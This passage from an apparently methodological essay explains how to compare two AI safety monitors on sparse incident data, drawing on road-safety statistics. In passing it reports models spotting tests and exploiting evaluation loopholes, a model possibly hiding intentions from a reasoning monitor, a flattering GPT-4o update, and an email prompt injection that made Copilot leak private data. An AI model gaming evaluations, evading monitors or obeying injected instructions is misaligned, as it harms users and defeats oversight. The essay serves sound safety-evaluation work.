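This is only a partial test of prediction, because the study starts from incidents and looks back, so it does not count warnings that no incident followed. A company that listed all 24 types of risk every year would score 100%, like a monitor that flags everything. Indiscriminate warnings are a realistic concern. In earlier cybersecurity research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, but the link weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include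 such warnings regardless of their actual risk.

The study's result also does not rest on any identified severe events. The study matches incidents with warnings by type of risk and counts all 1,901 incidents equally, so it gives no separate result for the worst ones. The hit rate could be 45% whether companies foresaw nearly all the severe incidents or almost none of them.

Evaluation scores might be poor predictors even with better incident data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good score may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. They also find that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime remain limited, so even a good predictor would be hard to check.

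Records that companies collect themselves can also favor the monitor used to collect them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. If a company records only the incidents that its own monitor flags, that monitor will have caught every incident on record. A rival monitor can at best match it, even if the rival would have caught many incidents that the company never noticed.

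A fair comparison of two monitors requires incidents found by some means other than the monitors being compared, and the original logs, so that both monitors can review the same material. Anthropic could try several monitors on its incidents because it had kept the transcripts. News reports rarely contain anything a monitor could review, so entries based on them can suggest what a monitor should look for but cannot show which monitor is better.

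## Comparing two safety measures on a short incident record

News reports rarely show which of two monitors is better, but a company that keeps its own logs can run both on the same material and score them every month. In an invented example, a company does this for 24 months. As before, a positive loss differential favours B. Over the first 23 months, the differential averages 0.2 a month, with a standard deviation of 1. In month 24, A misses a severe incident that B catches, and the differential is 30.

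| | All 24 months | Without month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| B's total lead | 34.6 | 4.6 |
| B's average lead | 1.44 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| 95% interval for the average | −1.2 to 4.0 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| t | 1.15 | 0.96 |

Month 24 accounts for 87% of B's total lead. The t-statistic is far below 1.96 in both columns, unlike in the US growth forecasts, where leaving out 2020 showed a strong and steady lead. B has at most a small lead in the ordinary months. If its true advantage in ordinary months is 0.2, the company would need about 196 of them, or 16 years, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

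### What the MAX procedure adds

The company can also use the MAX procedure, which Iacone and colleagues apply to economic forecasts, to check whether month 24 was unusual for its monitors. With months 1 to 23 as the reference period, the false-positive rate is 1 in 24, or 4.2%. The squared differential in month 24 is 900, while the largest in the earlier months is about 5 if the differentials are roughly normally distributed, so month 24 counts as an episode under this procedure.

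This result shows only that month 24 differed from the months before it. Because the procedure squares the differentials, it would have given the same result if A had caught the incident and B had missed it.

As with the S test, the stated false-positive rate holds only if the company chose month 24 before it knew what would happen. If it had used the first 12 months as the reference period and checked every month after that, the rate would have been 12 in 24, or 50%.

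### A clear winner between equal monitors

Suppose monitors A and B each catch half of all severe incidents, independently of each other. For any one incident, there is a 25% chance that both catch it, a 25% chance that neither does, and a 50% chance that only one does. Half of all severe incidents will therefore make one monitor look better than the other, even though the two are equally good.

One incident is weak evidence about which measure is better, as a likelihood ratio shows. If B catches 70% of severe incidents and A catches 50%, the chance that only B catches a given one is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. If both catch half, it is 25%. The incident in month 24 therefore favours "B is better" over "they are equal" by a factor of 1.4. Someone who had considered the two equally likely would now give "B is better" a 58% chance. Even if "B is better" meant that B catches 90% and A only 10%, the factor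 would be just 3.2.

### Intervals for small catch rates

Now suppose the company has collected ten severe incidents, of which B caught nine and A caught seven. The usual 95% interval for a proportion adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It works badly here because it puts B's catch rate between 71% and 109%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval and several alternatives on simulated language-model test results. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. A caught or missed incident is a yes-or-no outcome, like a right or wrong answer, so the same methods apply to catch rates.

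| Method | B (9 of 10) | A (7 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 71%–109% | 42%–98% |
| Wilson | 60%–98% | 40%–89% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 55%–99.7% | 35%–93% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 59%–98% | 39%–89% |

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. It calculates the standard error from each possible rate instead of the observed share, so the interval still has some width after a perfect score. If a monitor caught ten out of ten, the Wilson interval would be 72% to 100%, while the usual method would give 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval is safe but wider than necessary.

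The intervals for A and B overlap over most of their length. A better comparison is the difference between the two rates. If we treat the two sets of results as unrelated, the Bayesian calculation gives an 84% chance that B's true catch rate is higher, and a 95% interval of about −16 to +49 percentage points for the difference. An 84% chance is a good reason to choose B if the monitors cost the same, but it is not strong evidence that B is better.

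Both monitors reviewed the same ten incidents, and only the incidents that one caught and the other missed help to rank them. A missed three incidents and B missed one. If A also missed the incident that B missed, B caught two that A missed, and A caught none that B missed. If A caught that incident, B caught three that A missed, and A caught one that B missed. Two equally good monitors would produce a split at least this uneven 50% of the time in the first case and 62.5% of the time in the second.

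If eight of the ten incidents share a cause, such as the same misconfigured test environment, the evidence is weaker still. The company then has three episodes, one of which contains eight incidents. Extended to groups of different sizes, the formula for similar prompts gives this effective number of incidents:

n² / [sum over groups of m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

Here m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. With ρ = 0.5, the ten incidents provide as much information as 100/38, or about 2.6, independent incidents. Using this number as the sample size in the Wilson formula gives rough intervals of 33% to 99% for B and 21% to 95% for A.

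Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate produced reliable intervals. A company could use such a model for its incidents, but with three groups, the answer would depend heavily on how much the groups are assumed to differ.

### When a bad episode prompts the change

Companies often replace a safety measure just after something goes wrong. They then compare incidents before and after the change, which favours the new measure even if it has no effect. A very bad period is usually bad partly by chance, so a more ordinary one tends to follow, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

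De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues measured regression to the mean at dangerous intersections in Flanders, Belgium, in *The Magnitude of the Regression to the Mean Effect in Traffic Crashes*. The government chose the intersections for their crash records in 1997–1999 but didn't start to redesign them until 2003. The crash records from 2000–2002 therefore show what happens after a bad period when nobody does anything.

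| | Intersections | Change in crashes | Change after allowing for the general trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes with injuries | 169 | −13% | −5% to −9% |
| Severe crashes | 143 | −36% | −21% to −24% |

The ranges come from two ways of measuring the general trend. A useless safety measure introduced in 2000 would have seemed to prevent more than a third of severe crashes, and more than a fifth even after correcting for the trend.

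These figures may be too low because they give little weight to intersections with few crashes in the second period, where numbers fell most. In a second calculation, De Pauw and colleagues attribute an average fall of 37% in severe crashes to regression to the mean. At intersections that had averaged at least two severe crashes a year, the fall was 54%. For all injury crashes, the effect was much smaller, about 9%, because chance matters less when counts are higher. Severe AI incidents are rare, so a comparison before and after a change is likely to exaggerate their decline too.

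The standard correction, called empirical Bayes, estimates what would have happened without the change:

expected incidents = w × average of comparable cases + (1 − w) × the case's own record

The weight w is larger when comparable cases differ little from one another, because an extreme record is then more likely to be luck. Suppose a company runs an AI agent in 50 offices, which average two incidents each per quarter. If the offices' true rates have a variance of 1 and incidents otherwise occur at random, w is 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds. For an office that had eight incidents last quarter, the expected number next quarter is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 8 = 4. A new monitor installed there would seem to halve incidents even if it prevented none.

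When De Pauw and colleagues applied this correction to the Flemish data, the falls disappeared, and the remaining changes were not statistically significant. Choosing the comparable cases is difficult, however. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) quotes an analyst who would gladly allow for regression to the mean if given an appropriate mean.

The estimated effect of British speed cameras depends heavily on that choice. At a sample of urban sites with mobile cameras, fatal and serious collisions were 51.6% lower than expected after allowing for the general trend, but only 17.6% lower after a further correction for regression to the mean. Allsop argues that this correction was probably too large. The comparison used ordinary roads with the same speed limits, but a site qualified for a camera only if it had a history of speeding and speed-related collisions. Its normal collision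 rate was therefore probably higher than the comparison roads', and less of its bad record was due to luck than the correction implied. The sample was also unrepresentative, with more than a third of the mobile sites in South Wales.

Allsop still concludes that cameras prevented about 1,000 deaths and serious injuries in the year to March 2004. Part of the evidence is that drivers slowed down. Across many studies, deaths and serious injuries vary roughly with the cube of average speed, so the 16% fall in speed at fixed urban cameras implies about 41% fewer, and the 3.5% fall at mobile urban cameras implies about 10% fewer. Speed is a useful check because thousands of vehicles pass each site, so chance affects the average speed less than it affects a count of a few collisions. A safety team could get a similar check by planting examples of misbehaviour in its logs and measuring how many each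 monitor catches.

Even a sound estimate may not apply elsewhere. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) cites an earlier study of mobile cameras in North Yorkshire that found a 20% reduction and a study of the Northumbria Police area that found only 7%.

Another solution is to wait. Transport Scotland, a Scottish government agency, says the ideal baseline is a three-year period after the decision to install a camera, because nobody chose that period for its bad record, but that this rarely happens. A company that has just had a severe incident won't want to wait either, but it can run the old and new monitors side by side. Both then face the same incidents, so a return to the normal incident rate affects them equally.

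Running monitors A and B side by side doesn't make the original incident fair evidence. Suppose the company tried ten candidate monitors on the incident A missed, and each had a 50% chance of catching it. About five would catch it, and A would look worse than all five. If the company picks B because it caught that incident, the comparison should start with the following month.

A quiet period after the change is also weak evidence that it worked. In Flanders, 33 of the 143 intersections had no severe crashes in 2000–2002, which looks like a 100% reduction, although nobody had changed anything. If a company has a severe AI incident in one month out of 24 on average, it has a 60% chance of going a year without one.

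### Changing exposure

Incident counts also depend on how much people use a system. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* notes that deaths on British roads stayed at about 1,800 a year from 2010 to 2016 while traffic grew, so deaths per mile fell. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, warns that its crash counts for automated vehicles are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the distance they travel. A company with more crashes may simply have driven many more miles.

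Suppose monitor A missed four incidents in a million agent sessions last year, and its replacement, B, missed six in three million this year. B missed more incidents in total but only half as many per million sessions. The difference could still be luck. If both monitors missed incidents at the same rate per session, B would have six or fewer of the ten misses 22% of the time.

Running both monitors on the same sessions removes this unfairness but not the effect of growing use. If use of the agent doubles every six months, the last six months of a 24-month record contain 53% of all sessions. A comparison of total losses then mostly reflects those six months, even without a severe incident. Losses per session give early and late months equal weight, which is better for judging the monitors but worse for estimating total harm.

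Recent months can also look safer than they were because some reports arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes borrowing a method from disease surveillance called "nowcasting", which estimates how many recent cases are still missing from the count. Without such a correction, a newly adopted monitor appears to have prevented incidents that happened but that nobody has reported yet.

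### Replaced models

The tests for short episodes assume that the loss differentials had a stable distribution during the reference period. New models can break this assumption several times a year. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often ChatGPT gave a harmful or inadequate reply in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The rate was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after a new default model arrived, and 8% from October after an update. Their 2025 average across all chatbots was 33%, which doesn't match the ChatGPT rate in any of these periods.

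A system can change without getting a new name, so a company that records only the model's name would miss the change. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial. The following month, an edit to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations.

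In the 24-month example, suppose the agent got a new model at the start of month 19. The reference period can then include only months 19 to 23, and the false-positive rate of the MAX procedure rises from 1 in 24 to 1 in 6, or 17%. The company could use weeks instead of months, although the record would still contain the same number of severe incidents. With about 21 reference weeks and one monitored week, the rate would be 1 in 22, or 4.5%, provided that losses in neighbouring weeks are not too closely related.

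Old transcripts are only a partial substitute. The company can rerun both monitors on them, but they show only how the old model misbehaved. If the new model hides its intentions better, a monitor that reads its reasoning may lose an advantage it had on every earlier transcript.

Changes in how people classify incidents cause a similar problem. Sidhu and colleagues point out that technical categories designed before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other", but constantly revising them would make old and new records hard to compare. If the company changes its severity scale, it should regrade the old incidents before comparing the monitors.

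### What to fix in advance and what to report

Many of these problems get worse when a company makes its choices after seeing the results. It should write down five things before scoring either monitor:

1. **The question.** Mengesha and colleagues suggest the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" For a monitor, this could be "Among agent sessions with internet access, how many unauthorised actions went unflagged per month?"
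2. **The loss.** This includes the severity scale, the penalty for a false alarm, and any limit on the loss from one incident.
3. **The rule for grouping incidents into episodes.** For example, incidents with the same misconfiguration could count as one episode.
4. **The dates.** The record should end on a date chosen beforehand, not just after a severe incident. The company should also decide which changes to the model, its instructions or its tools start a new reference period.
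5. **The difference that would change the decision.** If B costs one unit a month more than A, a lead of 0.2 in ordinary months isn't enough.

The results should appear with and without each episode, together with the number of sessions, the model versions, and the number of severe episodes that each monitor caught. For the 24-month record, a fair summary would be:

*Monitor B's losses were 34.6 units lower than A's over 24 months. One incident, which B caught and A missed, accounts for 30 of these. In the other 23 months, B's average lead was 0.2 units, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.6. One incident is too few to show which monitor is more likely to catch the next.*

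A company that reported only the 34.6 units would overstate its evidence for B, and one that reported only the 23 ordinary months would leave out the most harmful event in the record.

### Acting on one severe incident

The company can act before it has a statistically significant result. One severe incident shows that a particular failure is possible, and the company may learn from the logs how to prevent it. Ezell and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which red-teamers put malicious instructions in an email and got the system to reveal private information. The developer could filter incoming text more strictly, and customers could restrict which data the agent can reach. Neither step requires knowing how common such attacks are or which monitor catches them best.

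An investigation needs evidence that incident counts don't contain. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used. They look for causes in how developers built the system, in the circumstances of its use, and in the agent's errors, such as misreading a request. An incident can have causes of all three kinds, and removing any one may prevent a repeat.

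Some laws also require a report after a single incident. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

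Whether to switch from monitor A to monitor B depends on the costs. Suppose severe incidents occur once in 24 months on average, each missed one costs 30 units, and B costs one unit a month more than A. B's small lead in ordinary months is worth about 0.2 units a month. To cover the remaining 0.8 units, B's catch rate for severe incidents would have to be about 65 percentage points higher than A's. One incident is poor evidence for such a large gap. If B costs the same as A, even weak evidence in its favour is enough reason to switch.

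Running both monitors may be better than choosing between them. If each independently catches half of severe incidents, adding B to A catches another quarter of them. This saves 0.25 × 30/24, or about 0.31 units a month, so adding B is worthwhile if its running costs and extra false alarms total less than that. B doesn't have to be better than A, as long as the two miss different incidents. Month 24 shows directly that at least one severe incident can get past A but not B.

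The saving is uncertain because we don't know precisely how often severe incidents occur. One severe incident in 24 months is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monthly rate between 0.1% and 21%, so the second monitor could save between 0.01 and 1.6 units a month. A company that could not survive a severe incident may reasonably pay for B even if the best estimate of the saving is below the price. If it can afford only one live monitor, it can switch to B and occasionally run A on the stored logs, so that the next severe incident tests both.
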